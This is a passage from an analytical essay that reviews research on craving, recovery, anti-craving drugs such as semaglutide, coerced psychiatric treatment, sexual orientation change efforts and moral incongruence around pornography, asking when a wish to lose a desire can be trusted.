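*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a 2007 experiment in which Badger and colleagues tested whether people are aware of any effect their cravings have on their judgements. The participants were 13 people who had been addicted to heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. Over eight weeks, they made real choices between various sums of money and an extra dose in five days' time, on top of their regular one. They sometimes chose just before a regular dose, when they were craving, and sometimes just after it, when they were sated.

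Patients valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when they were craving and $35 when they were sated. In both cases, they would receive it when their next regular dose was overdue and they were craving again, so patients who fully understood this should have valued it about the same both times. When craving patients chose between cash and an immediate extra dose, they valued the dose at a median of $75. The sated patients' $35 was less than half of this, so they seem to have badly underestimated how much they would want the dose when the time came.

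The study was small, and it may have missed the people with the strongest cravings. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes a companion study with the same schedule and number of patients, who were probably the same people. Another 13 patients started the companion study but didn't continue because they failed drug tests or never came back.

*Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* reports a similar result from a larger study. The psychologist Michael Sayette and his colleagues assigned 98 smokers to three groups. One group predicted, while calm, how much they would value smoking when they were craving in a later session. A second group made the same prediction while craving, and a third attended only a craving session, for comparison. The calm group underestimated how much they would value smoking, but the craving group did not. *Trouble Quitting?*,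 from the Association for Psychological Science, points out that most smokers who decide to quit aren't craving a cigarette at the time, so they can't foresee how they will feel when they are.

People also make the opposite mistake. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* notes that smokers who are craving overestimate how much they will want cigarettes in future. Badger's experiment couldn't have detected this error, because the later dose always came when patients would be craving. The craving patients were probably more accurate only because they were predicting a state like their current one. If the extra dose had been due an hour after a regular one, the sated patients might have been more accurate.

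A smoker who throws away her cigarettes while calm may therefore have little idea how she'll feel by the evening, and one who buys a carton during a craving may overestimate how many she'll want at the weekend. Researchers can't assume that the calm judgement is the considered one, since someone who has forgotten what craving is like lacks relevant information. A smoker who underestimates her cravings while calm will probably also underestimate how much a cure would be worth to her, which could weaken her wish to be rid of them.

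### Drug use as a choice

Some economists and philosophers argue that drug use in addiction is less alien to users than the language of demons suggests. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addicts are rational. In their theory, a good is addictive if using more of it in the past makes a person use more now, and people take this effect into account when deciding how much to use.

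A made-up example shows how addiction could be rational. Suppose *n* is the number of days out of the past ten on which a woman used a drug. A day on the drug is worth 12 − *n* to her, and a day off it is worth 10 − 2*n*. If she never uses it, every day is worth 10. If she uses it daily, every day is worth only 2, but her first day off would be worth −10 because of withdrawal.

Suppose her only options are to use daily or quit for good. If she gave future days full weight, quitting would leave her better off from the fourteenth day. But if she gives each day 10% less weight than the day before, the misery of the first week outweighs everything that follows, and she keeps using. With the same attitude to the future, she would never have started daily use. Becker and Murphy suggested that a crisis such as a divorce can lead people to start.

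This woman is consistent and never breaks a plan, but she would gladly take a pill that erased the effects of her past use, because every day afterwards would be worth 10. A perfectly rational drug user can therefore want to be rid of the desire, though nobody could tell from her drug use that she would take the pill.

The psychologist Gene Heyman also treats addiction as a disorder of choice, but he thinks users choose badly. In the example, a day on the drug is better than a day off it whatever *n* is, so someone who looks only at today will use every day and end up with 2 instead of 10. Heyman argues that people become addicted by comparing options one day at a time, and that they would choose differently if they compared whole ways of living. Such a person could sincerely prefer the sober life when she thinks about her life as a whole and still prefer the drug each time she decides what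 to do today.

Responses to incentives support the view that users make choices. In contingency management, clinics pay people or give them other rewards for abstaining. Vandaele and Daeppen report that this has worked reliably across many studies, although Daeppen finds that clinics rarely use it. Animals respond to alternatives too. *Craving for drugs* (Pickard, 2024) describes early experiments in which rats with unlimited cocaine and little else to do kept pressing a lever for the drug, and 90% of them died within three weeks. But when rats can choose between a drug and another reward, such as sweet water, most soon prefer the other reward, and only about 10% stick with the drug.

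Pickard concludes that cravings are not irresistible. Robinson and Berridge agree that addicts can often resist, so on their view craving distorts people's choices without taking them away. But they think addiction can still be compulsive, because people will probably give in eventually to an intense urge that keeps returning. Someone who resists 99 urges out of 100, for example, has only about a 37% chance of resisting all of the next 100, if each is equally hard to resist.

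Responding to a reward for staying off a drug doesn't show whether someone accepts the craving. An unwilling addict might stay off it because the payment gave him the help he needed, and a willing one might do it for the money and go back to the drug when the payments stopped.

### Willing users

Pickard thinks people crave drugs for several reasons. Some cravings are responses to cues, as Robinson and Berridge describe. Others are for an effect of the drug, such as relief from distress, and still others come from attachment to the drug itself. Someone who drinks to cope with grief might want to be rid of the grief and see drinking as the best help available. It isn't clear that removing her craving but not her grief would help her.

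People may also value being an addict. Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage With Nothing but Cocaine*, suggests that for some people drug use is so central to their friendships and daily routines that they can't imagine who they would be without it. Her evidence is mostly indirect. The psychologist Robert West asked smokers who had quit that week whether they saw themselves as smokers or ex-smokers. Six months later, half of those who said ex-smoker were still not smoking, while all of those who said smoker had relapsed. Pickard reasons that if seeing themselves as ex-smokers helps people abstain, seeing themselves as addicts may help keep them using. But the study was informal, and those who called themselves ex-smokers may simply have had good reasons to be more confident that they would succeed.

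Flanagan's *The Shame of Addiction* (2013) quotes a letter in which Pickard describes patients with severe personality disorders who don't want friends and have a "relationship" with drugs instead. Others, in her experience, are too grandiose to look critically at their lives. These patients may be unusual, but reluctance to seek help is common. Henden cites an American government estimate that 21.1 million people needed treatment for drug or alcohol use in 2006 but weren't getting it, and that only 4.5% of them thought they needed it.

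The other 95% were not necessarily willing addicts. Some may have wanted to quit without professional help, and others may have given up hope. Pickard's *Denial in addiction* (2016) offers another possibility, that some users don't fully recognise the harm drugs are doing them. A man in denial may wholeheartedly endorse his drinking, but perhaps wouldn't if he understood what it was doing to his liver.

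The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu question the claims of people who say they use drugs against their will. Drug use carries such stigma that users have a strong reason to say this whether or not it is true. Foddy and Savulescu think most addicts use drugs because they really want to, and that an addiction is just a strong desire for pleasure.

Neither measuring craving nor counting diagnoses can show how many drug users are unwilling. Willing users crave drugs too, and a patient can be diagnosed without ever having wanted to use less. American psychiatrists diagnose a substance use disorder when a patient has at least two of eleven symptoms, and classify it as severe when the patient has at least six. Craving is one of the eleven, and wanting or repeatedly trying to cut down is another, so even a severe diagnosis doesn't require a desire to use less.

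Research on craving thus supports only part of premise 3. Strong wanting can persist when a person gets little pleasure from a drug and thinks it worthless, so a strong craving does not prove that the person values the drug. It also does not prove that they reject it, and a system that assumed every patient with strong cravings was an unwilling addict would be right about some patients but override the wishes of the others.

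## What people say after recovery or treatment

Retrospective endorsement is approval, given afterwards, of a change in one's desires or of a restriction once imposed. A man who used to crave whisky every evening gives the first kind when he says he is glad to have lost the craving. While he still had it, he could only guess whether he would be glad. Psychiatric patients give the second kind when they say that doctors were right to treat them against their will.

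What people say after recovery or treatment looks like the best available evidence for premise 3, because they have lived both with the desire and without it. It also avoids the worry that someone wants to quit only because withdrawal is making her ill. But its value depends on which people researchers manage to ask and what exactly those people approve of.

### How many people recover

*Prevalence and Pathways of Recovery From Drug and Alcohol Problems* (John Kelly and colleagues, 2017) reports a national survey that asked American adults whether they had once had a drug or alcohol problem but no longer did. Of the 39,809 people approached, 63.4% responded. According to Faces & Voices of Recovery, an advocacy organisation, 9.1% said yes, which implies about 22 million adults. In the telephone survey reported in *The UK National Recovery Survey* (Day, Manitsa and colleagues, 2024), 102 of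 2,061 people (5%) said they had overcome such a problem.

Both figures leave out people who still have a problem, so neither is a recovery rate. Faces & Voices of Recovery also summarises a 2020 analysis by Jones and colleagues that includes them. Of the 27.5 million American adults who said they had ever had a problem, 75% said they no longer had one.

Surveys that apply diagnostic criteria, instead of asking people whether they have a problem, produce similar results. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* reports results from 1992 for American adults who had been dependent on alcohol more than a year earlier. About 28% still met the criteria for dependence or for abuse, a milder diagnosis. Another 22% had stopped drinking, and the other 50% were drinking without meeting either set of criteria, though some of them still drank heavily.

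Almost half of the people in Kelly's survey who had overcome a problem did so without help, according to Massachusetts General Hospital, where he works. In two Canadian surveys from 1989 and 1993, more than three-quarters of people who had recovered from alcohol problems did so without treatment, although their problems were milder than dependence.

A one-time survey can't show how long recovery lasts. Someone who has been sober for two months is counted as recovered even if he later starts drinking again. Relapse can be common even among people who consider themselves to have quit, as it was among the new ex-smokers in Robert West's informal study.

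These surveys also don't show whether the desire has gone. A woman who last drank ten years ago but thinks about wine every evening could truthfully tell Kelly that she no longer has a problem. So could a man who never thinks about alcohol, or one who enjoys a glass on Sundays. The diagnostic criteria used in 1992 wouldn't have distinguished them either, because American psychiatrists didn't add craving to the list of symptoms until 2013. If the woman says she is glad she stopped, she is endorsing not drinking, but she can't be endorsing the loss of her desire because she still has it.

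### Drugs that weaken the desire

It is better to ask people whose craving has faded, and some drugs are meant to reduce craving. American regulators have approved three drugs for alcohol use disorder: disulfiram, acamprosate and naltrexone. Disulfiram makes people nauseous if they drink, so it deters drinking as a commitment contract would, but it isn't meant to change how much they want to drink. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, which makes alcohol less rewarding.

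The evidence on naltrexone mostly concerns drinking. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which a long-acting form of the drug reduced heavy drinking days by about 1.2 a month compared with placebo. Patients may have wanted alcohol less, or they may have enjoyed the first drink less and so not had a second.

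Newer drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite, provide more direct evidence about craving. The best known is semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. Doctors prescribe these drugs for diabetes and obesity, and some patients found they had also lost interest in alcohol.

Klausen and colleagues tested semaglutide in Copenhagen on 108 people with obesity who were seeking help for their drinking. Half received weekly injections of semaglutide for 26 weeks and half received a placebo, and everyone could have up to ten therapy sessions. The researchers measured craving with the Penn Alcohol Craving Scale, a 0-to-30 questionnaire about how often and how strongly people thought about drinking in the past week. Scores fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and 6.1 on placebo. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points on semaglutide and 26 on placebo. The drug seems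 to have weakened craving, but the placebo group improved about two-thirds as much, perhaps because of the therapy or because people tend to seek help when their drinking is at its worst.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, had earlier tested low doses on 48 adults who were not seeking treatment, and excluded anyone trying to cut down. Over nine weeks, craving fell more on semaglutide than on placebo. Participants on the drug also drank less on drinking days, but drank on about as many days as the placebo group.

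These participants matter for premise 3 because they were not seeking to have a desire removed. Some may have been willing drinkers, and if their craving faded, they lost a desire they were content to have. The trial measured drinking, craving, depression and side effects, but not whether participants welcomed the change.

In a third trial, it is unclear what semaglutide weakened, because two measures of craving gave different results. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that Joseph Schacht and colleagues gave 50 adults semaglutide tablets or a placebo for eight weeks. In the sixth week, participants held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes and rated their craving (also described in Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption*, 2026). These ratings did not differ significantly between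 the groups, but craving on the Penn questionnaire, which asks about the past week, fell more with semaglutide than with the placebo.

The drug may make cravings rarer without making them weaker when a drink is in someone's hand. The laboratory test may also have been too crude, since it relied on a single rating. Or the questionnaire may have reflected participants' expectations. People on placebo were more likely than those on semaglutide to guess their group correctly, and someone who realizes she is on placebo may report more craving because she is disappointed.

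It also isn't clear that weaker wanting explains the drop in drinking. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, a 2026 editorial, lists weaker reward, weight loss and an aversion caused by the treatment as possible explanations. In the Copenhagen trial, 57% of patients on semaglutide had nausea at some point, compared with 7% on placebo. Klausen and colleagues doubt that nausea explains the effect, because it usually passed. If nausea did explain it, the drug would be closer to disulfiram than to a cure for craving.

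### Why people stop taking the drugs

If patients disliked losing a desire, they might stop taking the drug. Few people stopped in these trials. Hendershot and colleagues recorded no one stopping because of the treatment, and 47 of Schacht's 50 participants finished. In Copenhagen, six people left the semaglutide group. Four left because of side effects, one left because the drug wasn't working, and one lost contact. Fourteen left the placebo group, five of them after getting a prescription for semaglutide elsewhere. Those five evidently wanted the drug, though people with obesity also had reason to want it for weight loss.

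A trial of pemvidutide, which acts on receptors for GLP-1 and another hormone, had the opposite pattern. Fierce Biotech's *Altimmune's next-gen GLP-1 curbs heavy drinking* reports that patients on the drug had 4.2 fewer heavy drinking days a week than before, compared with 2.75 fewer on placebo. Five patients on the drug stopped treatment because of problems such as vomiting and fatigue, while nobody on placebo did.

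Stopping is much more common outside trials. *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* (Chong, Ko and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which more than half of patients stopped taking GLP-1 drugs within a year. Patients in the paper's own study talked about cost and side effects, and some were thinking of switching because the drug seemed to be losing its effect. Neither stopping nor continuing clearly shows whether patients want to be rid of their cravings. A woman who stops because she can't afford the injections may still wish her cravings had stayed away, and a man who continues may be putting up with a lost pleasure for the sake of his blood sugar.

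### What patients say about wanting less

Patients' own accounts help to separate these reasons. Chong and colleagues interviewed 31 patients at an obesity clinic, 16 who were still losing weight and 15 whose weight had settled. Many described relief from "food noise", the constant thought of what to eat next. One said she used to be consumed by food. Many found the silence unexpected and liberating. These patients come close to endorsing the loss of a desire, because they welcomed the absence of these thoughts in itself, as well as the lost weight.

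Others had mixed feelings. Some patients said food no longer tasted good, and one compared toast to cardboard. This was more common among people with nausea, while some without it enjoyed meals more because they ate slowly. Watson's observation that people would miss hunger if it disappeared seems true of only some of these patients. *A qualitative study of the mental health outcomes* reports that patients on similar drugs were extremely positive about their smaller appetites, although some had to force themselves to eat.

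The desire often came back, at least in part. Five of the 15 patients whose weight had settled said their hunger had returned, though weaker than before treatment. Several also reported renewed cravings, and one had to keep telling herself that she didn't want the food. Because she has experienced strong craving, then relief, and then some craving again, her opinion is worth more than that of someone two months into treatment, who may be judging the drug at its best.

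Interviewees may also approve of a treatment so broadly that it's hard to tell which effects they value. *What Are the Experiences, Views and Perceptions of Patients, Carers and Clinicians* summarises interviews with people who had taken tirzepatide, a related drug, in a trial for type 2 diabetes. Of these, 96% were willing to continue and all would recommend it. But 96% mentioned better blood sugar as a benefit and 93% mentioned weight loss, while 79% mentioned a smaller appetite. Their recommendation of the drug as a whole is therefore weak evidence that they were glad to want less food.

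The same problem arises with drinking. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,009 American adults, 368 of whom had used a GLP-1 drug. Nearly half of the users who drank when they started the drug said they cut back within three months. Lori Uscher-Pines, who led the study, says doctors she interviewed told her that patients generally reported fewer cravings for alcohol. Most of these people presumably took the drug to lose weight or control diabetes. Some may have been relieved to want less alcohol, while others may have missed looking forward to a drink.

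### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

Some of the most detailed evidence on restrictions comes from people with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of mania or depression with healthier periods in between. During a severe episode, some refuse treatment that they would accept when well. A self-binding directive is an instruction, agreed while the person is well, for clinicians to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that patients can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. Dutch law, unlike German law, explicitly provides for such directives.

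Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied online survey answers from 932 people with the disorder. Of these, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 10% thought it wasn't, and nearly all the rest were undecided. Among the 463 supporters who explained their view, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Many described the ill self as a different person, whose refusals did not express what they really wanted.

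Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 held that their thinking during an episode is valid. One enjoyed being manic, felt productive, and reported making important progress in life at those times, but feared that a psychiatrist would insist on treating mania as well as depression. Others accepted that their judgement changes but thought they still had a right to make bad decisions.

Support for self-binding was no lower among people who had experienced compulsory treatment. Gergel and colleagues' figures imply that 165 of the 193 respondents who had been in hospital under a detention order supported it (85%), compared with about 80% of the others. The sample was far from typical, however. Bipolar UK, a charity, sent the survey to 20,134 people on its mailing list, and only 5.6% completed it. The question also began by telling respondents that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

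More importantly, the survey asked about a hypothetical. Respondents who supported being overruled in the future were well when they answered, and their answers don't show whether they would still approve after doctors had forced treatment on them.

### Approving of treatment once refused

Psychiatrists sometimes justify forced treatment by predicting that the patient will be grateful. *Coercion in psychiatric care* calls this the "Thank you" test. It cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients, depending on the study, later thought that their involuntary admission was justified or that the treatment had helped. Those are different judgements, since a patient can think that a treatment helped but that nobody had the right to impose it.

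*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* followed patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, 847 of the 1,353 people interviewed (62.6%) approved of having been admitted, and the rest disapproved. Approval was lower among patients whom staff had medicated by force (58%) than among the others (65%). Women and people with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder were also less likely to approve.

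In an English study that interviewed patients after a year, only 40% of them thought their admission was justified, according to *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*. The European and English studies covered different patients and hospitals, so the lower English figure doesn't show that gratitude fades. A substantial minority in the European study and a majority in the English one had not come to approve of their admission by the end of follow-up.

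Even patients who later approve of their admission may not have changed their minds. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* reports Norwegian research in which nearly a third of patients admitted involuntarily said soon afterwards that they wanted to be in hospital. If these patients approve three months later, their approval isn't a result of recovery. To find out how many patients came to endorse a treatment they had refused, a researcher would have to ask them at admission what they want and leave this group out.

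People also approve of the result while rejecting how it came about. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* describes patients who remembered hospital as a loss of control. Over half had received compulsory treatment. Many later accepted that they had needed to be there, especially to restore their nutrition. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, found that some patients remembered restrictions as protection and others as violation. Patients with either kind of memory can say that their treatment was justified, but this doesn't show that they are glad to have lost the desire that led them to refuse it.

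### The people nobody asks

Suppose 100 people enter a programme to overcome a craving. Forty succeed, and 90% of them tell researchers they are glad the craving has gone. The other 60 relapse, drop out or die, and nobody interviews them. The reported approval rate is 90%, but only 36 of the 100 people who started are known to approve. The true rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 60 would have approved, to 96%, if all of them would have.

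The 90% could arise even in a group that was evenly split at the start. Suppose 50 of the 100 firmly want to be rid of the craving and 50 don't much mind having it. People who want something tend to try harder, so suppose 36 of the first group succeed and only four of the second. If nobody changes their mind, 36 of the 40 who succeed, or 90%, approve of losing the craving.

The missing people aren't necessarily opponents. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would be among the 60, though he would be glad to be free of his craving. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* warns that surveys of past drinkers depend on survivors' memories and may miss people who died. Some of those people may have wanted desperately to stop, so leaving them out could make unwanted desires to drink look rarer than they were.

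Real studies have gaps of this size. The European researchers reached only 66.7% of their patients at three months, so the patients known to approve made up about 42% of the full sample. Depending on what the unreached patients thought, the true figure could have been between 42% and 75%.

### Learned stories and changed selves

People who have recovered may also have learned how they are expected to describe it. Mutual-help groups and clinics teach people to tell their lives as a descent into addiction followed by recovery, and a member who says she misses drinking may be received less warmly. In Kelly's survey, 46% of the people who had overcome a problem described themselves as "in recovery". Day, Manitsa and colleagues (2023), in *A UK national study of prevalence and correlates*, note that people who have had such problems use the term differently from professionals. Two people who have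 lost the same desire could describe the loss quite differently.

The story a recovery group teaches its members may still be true. A group might help a man notice that drinking had been ruining his marriage, and his approval of sobriety would then rest on better information. If people who recovered without help were just as glad to have recovered as group members, teaching would be a less likely explanation for the approval.

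People may also approve of whatever they have become, which is harder to rule out. Suppose a pill removed a woman's love of music. A year later she might say that she doesn't miss it, concerts were expensive, and she enjoys her quiet evenings. Her approval would be sincere, and she would have known both lives, but she would be judging her old life by her new tastes. It would be odd to conclude that her love of music had been an unwanted desire.

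Someone who comes to love a drug may be as pleased with the change as someone who stops loving it. Researchers who count only the second person's approval as evidence have already decided which desires are good, but if they count both, retrospective approval can support opposite changes in the same desire.

People who have recovered may remember their earlier lives poorly, which weakens the claim that they know both lives. A former drinker may have forgotten how much a drink used to matter to her, including how much comfort it gave, much as the calm smokers and sated heroin patients underestimated their future cravings. She may also have forgotten how bad the craving felt, and so undervalue her freedom from it.

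### How to ask better

The first improvement is to ask everyone before treatment and keep asking them afterwards, whether or not the treatment works. The questions should ask about the desire separately from the behaviour, the side effects and the cost. Researchers could then see who wanted to lose the craving before treatment and whether successful treatment changed anyone's mind. They should report approval as a share of everyone who started, with a range that allows for the people they couldn't reach. Klausen and colleagues planned something similar for drinking, including a check that counted everyone with missing data as having returned to their original level.

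A randomised trial can also help control for approval that comes from learning to tell a particular story about recovery. If everyone receives the same therapy but only half receive the drug, both groups learn the same story. Any extra approval in the drug group is then more likely to come from the change in their desires, provided patients can't tell whether they received the drug. Nausea and weight loss make that difficult with GLP-1 drugs. Interviewers who don't work for the clinic would make it easier for patients to admit that they miss the old desire.

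Researchers could test whether people merely approve of their current state by asking them again once the desire has returned. Volunteers might take a drug that reduces craving for three months and a placebo for three months, in random order, and then choose which to repeat. Someone who is craving again and remembers the relief would be making that choice while she has the desire. If she asks for the drug back, and wants it for relief from the craving and not only for her weight or her liver, her approval is much harder to dismiss. Patients who stop GLP-1 drugs because of the cost are already in roughly this position, and researchers could ask them now.

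## Unwanted desires that come from stigma, moral rules or illness

If a patient has lived both with and without a craving and asks for the treatment back, her wish to be rid of the craving is probably her own. But people can try very hard to lose a desire that does them no harm. Many gay men and lesbians have asked therapists and clergy to rid them of their attraction to their own sex. The American Psychological Association's task force report *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009) describes that attraction as a normal and positive variant of human sexuality. If that is right, the desire may be more trustworthy than the wish to be rid of it, and premise 3 can be false even when premises 1 and 2 are true.

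### Who tried to change their sexual orientation

The task force reviewed research published in English between 1960 and 2007. In the early studies, most participants were white men, and courts had ordered many of them into treatment. In the later studies, most were well-educated men from conservative faiths, such as evangelical Christianity, Orthodox Judaism and the Mormon church. Researchers found many of these later participants through groups that promote attempts to change, so nobody knows how common the wish to change is.

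Some of these people believed that homosexuality was sinful and feared for their salvation. Others expected their families to reject them or their religious communities to expel them. Some had known gay life only through unhappy encounters in bars, and thought it was always lonely and desperate. Many gay people who never tried to change had the same fears and experiences, so these don't explain who sought treatment.

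A few patients had never asked to change their sexual orientation. They went to a therapist because they were confused and distressed about conflicts with the people around them, and the therapist offered to change their orientation. Their medical records would look like evidence of an unwanted desire, although it was the therapist who suggested the change.

### Whether the attempts worked

Only a few studies, all from 1969 to 1978, were designed well enough to isolate the effect of treatment, and only one compared treated people with untreated ones. Participants in these studies generally remained attracted to their own sex and did not become attracted to the other, though some showed weaker physical arousal. The task force concluded that lasting change was uncommon. Treatments meant to create an aversion left some people depressed, anxious or suicidal, or without any sexual feeling.

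The later studies were too weak to show whether the attempts worked or were safe. Some participants said the attempts had harmed them, while others valued being with people in the same position and getting help to live by their faith. The task force noted that religious groups that accept gay people offer similar support. It also found that some participants had changed what they called themselves and how they behaved, but that their attractions were unlikely to have changed.

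*Sexual Orientation Change Efforts, Identity Conflict, and Psychosocial Health* (Dehlin, 2015) reports a much larger 2011 survey of 1,612 current and former Mormons attracted to their own sex. 73% of the men and 43% of the women had tried to change their sexual orientation. They rated each method from 1 (severely harmful) to 5 (highly effective), where 3 meant no effect. The table gives results for the men. The last column comes from men who used the same method for another purpose.

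| Method | Share of men trying to change who used it | Average years | Rating when the aim was to change | Rating when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prayer, fasting and other religious effort | 77% | 12.4 | 2.57 | 3.39 |
| Private effort, such as suppressing thoughts | 58% | 11.2 | 2.88 | 3.93 |
| Counselling from church leaders | 50% | 7.3 | 2.58 | 3.06 |
| Psychotherapy | 37% | 4.7 | 3.23 | 3.96 |
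| Support groups | 15% | 3.6 | 3.24 | 4.22 |

Of the 1,019 people who had tried to change, none wrote that their same-sex attraction had gone. Thirty-two, or about 3%, described some kind of change, but 12 of them mentioned only their behaviour. One of the 1,019 reported both a heterosexual identity and attraction only to the other sex.

Psychotherapy and support groups received better ratings, but when people explained why a method had been effective, they usually described benefits other than losing their same-sex attraction, such as feeling less depressed or accepting that they were gay. One participant's therapist tried to treat the supposed causes of the attraction, and while they talked the participant decided to accept it. A system trained only on the ratings could wrongly infer that therapy removes the desire.

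Men who had tried to change reported nearly the same quality of life as those who hadn't, but more distress about their sexual identity and lower self-esteem. The attempts may have caused these differences, or distressed men may have been more likely to try to change. Dehlin advertised the survey to groups with a wide range of views, though one conservative group refused to publicise it. People who no longer felt any same-sex attraction may also have ignored a survey about it. The true success rate could therefore be somewhat higher than the survey implies, but the early experiments give little reason to think it is high.

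### Spitzer's study and his apology

The best-known evidence that people could change their sexual orientation came from the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who, according to Psychiatric News, had been instrumental in removing homosexuality from the American manual of mental disorders in 1973. In 2001 he announced the results of telephone interviews with 200 people who said they had changed, and he published them in 2003. Baptist Press reported that participants had to describe at least a minimal change towards heterosexuality that had lasted five years. Spitzer concluded that therapy was "sometimes successful" and found no evidence that it had harmed his participants.

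At the same conference in 2001, the psychologists Ariel Shidlo and Michael Schroeder presented a study of 202 people who had been through counselling to change their orientation, recruited partly through letters to groups that advocate it. Only 6 reported a shift to heterosexuality, according to Windy City Times' *Jesus Can Make You Straight* (2001). Spitzer's results were very different, largely because he had excluded everyone who reported no change.

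The journal printed 26 commentaries alongside Spitzer's paper, and in 2012 he told the journal that the main criticisms were largely correct. He wrote that the study's fatal flaw was that he had no way to tell whether people's accounts of change were true, since they might have been deceiving themselves or lying. The study could show only how people in this kind of therapy describe their own change. He apologised to the gay community and to anyone who had wasted time and energy on therapy because of his claims.

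Any study that relied on former drinkers' reports that their craving had gone would have the same flaw, unless it had a placebo group. Spitzer's study had none, and many people in religious programmes have strong reasons to believe that they have changed. The task force cites a study in which people who wanted to change largely because of their Christian convictions were more likely to see themselves as heterosexual afterwards.

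### What a system would have learned

Suppose a devout young man in a community like the one Dehlin surveyed tells an AI system that he wants to be rid of his attraction to men. He has prayed about it since he was 16, he pays a therapist, and he would take a pill to end it. This is better evidence of an unwanted desire than we have for most smokers. The system would therefore give his attraction little weight, and it might hide dating services from him and recommend another therapist. If it had learned from his whole community, it might do the same to men who had never tried to change.

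The therapy's failure doesn't by itself show that the system has misunderstood him. Most attempts to quit smoking also fail, yet smokers may sincerely want to be free of their cravings. Even if the pill existed and worked, we would still have to ask whether his wish should count.

Doubts about the young man's wish to lose his attraction to men concern where the wish came from. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has formed it to fit the options open to them, as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's desire for grapes adapts, whereas the young man is still attracted to men and may have adapted his opinion of that attraction. As with the harmless cigarette, he could ask himself whether he would still want the attraction gone if his family and church welcomed gay couples. If not, their acceptance would serve him as well as the pill.

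The sour grapes objection can also be made against acceptance. The task force mentions people who accepted their attractions only after trying and failing to change them. A sceptic could say that they, too, had made the best of what they couldn't alter. In Dehlin's survey, people who accepted a gay or bisexual identity reported less depression and a better quality of life. This counts in favour of acceptance, though happier people may also find it easier to accept themselves.

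### Feeling addicted to pornography

Moral rules can also affect how people describe a desire. Psychologists call it moral incongruence when people do something they believe is wrong. In *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, Grubbs, Perry and colleagues proposed that this conflict often explains why people feel addicted to pornography.

Both disapproval of pornography and the amount people watch seem to affect whether they feel addicted to it. For *Self-reported Addiction to Pornography in a Nationally Representative Sample*, Grubbs, Kraus and Perry (2019) surveyed 2,075 American adults. About 11% of men and 3% of women agreed at least partly that they were addicted to pornography. Agreement was more common among people who watched more, among religious people, and among those who watched despite thinking it wrong. In *Addiction or Transgression?*, which used a further national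 survey, Grubbs, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that religious people watched less than others, but that the amount they watched was more closely linked to feeling addicted than it was for others.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that each day per week a man watches pornography adds 0.2 points to how addicted he feels if he sees nothing wrong with it, and 0.5 points if he strongly disapproves of it. A man who strongly disapproves and watches two days a week would then feel as addicted as a man who sees nothing wrong with it and watches five. A system that used their answers to measure how strongly the desire drives their behaviour would treat the two men alike.

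K. Camille Hoagland, a member of Grubbs's research group, said in PsyPost's *Why are some people morally opposed to pornography?* that moral incongruence may be a better indicator of feeling addicted than use is. Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues (2026) found a bigger role for use in the largest study, *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use*, which analysed data from an international survey of 66,994 people. Feeling addicted was moderately to strongly linked to how often people watched, but only weakly linked to religiosity. However, people can disapprove of pornography without being religious, and in this study too, use was more closely linked to feeling addicted among those who disapproved more.

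Grubbs and Kraus followed people for a year and found that their use, how out of control they felt and how much they disapproved tended to change together. Disapproval may make people feel out of control, but none of this evidence shows that it does, because the feeling may also lead them to disapprove.

It is also unclear how much this conflict distresses people. *Profiles of problematic pornography use and religiosity-based moral incongruence* (Ince, Tiego and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,300 American and British men who used pornography. Between 4% and 8% were religious, disapproved of pornography and watched it fairly often, but showed little sign of having lost control. These men did not report unusual distress and were not especially likely to have sought or considered treatment. However, the treatment question mentioned only difficulty controlling their use, so it could have missed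 men who saw a counsellor about guilt.

A man who says he is addicted to pornography may have lost control, or he may be in control and think that what he does is wrong. He may want to be rid of the desire in either case, and a moral reason for wanting this can be carefully considered. But a system can't infer from the word "addicted" which problem he has. Software that blocks pornography might help a man who keeps breaking his own limits, but it would do less for someone who rarely watches it and is tormented by having watched it at all.

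### Hunger in anorexia nervosa

People with anorexia nervosa starve themselves, sometimes to death, and the desire they disown may be hunger. In *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) discuss a possible treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses to a chosen part of the brain. They draw on a theory by Park and colleagues, which uses the distinction between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge apply to drugs. On this theory, patients are drawn to some foods without liking them or being aware of the pull. Rich food threatens their pursuit of thinness, so as they starve they use more and more mental control to suppress the pull. The evidence is indirect and comes from patients' reaction times when they choose between options.

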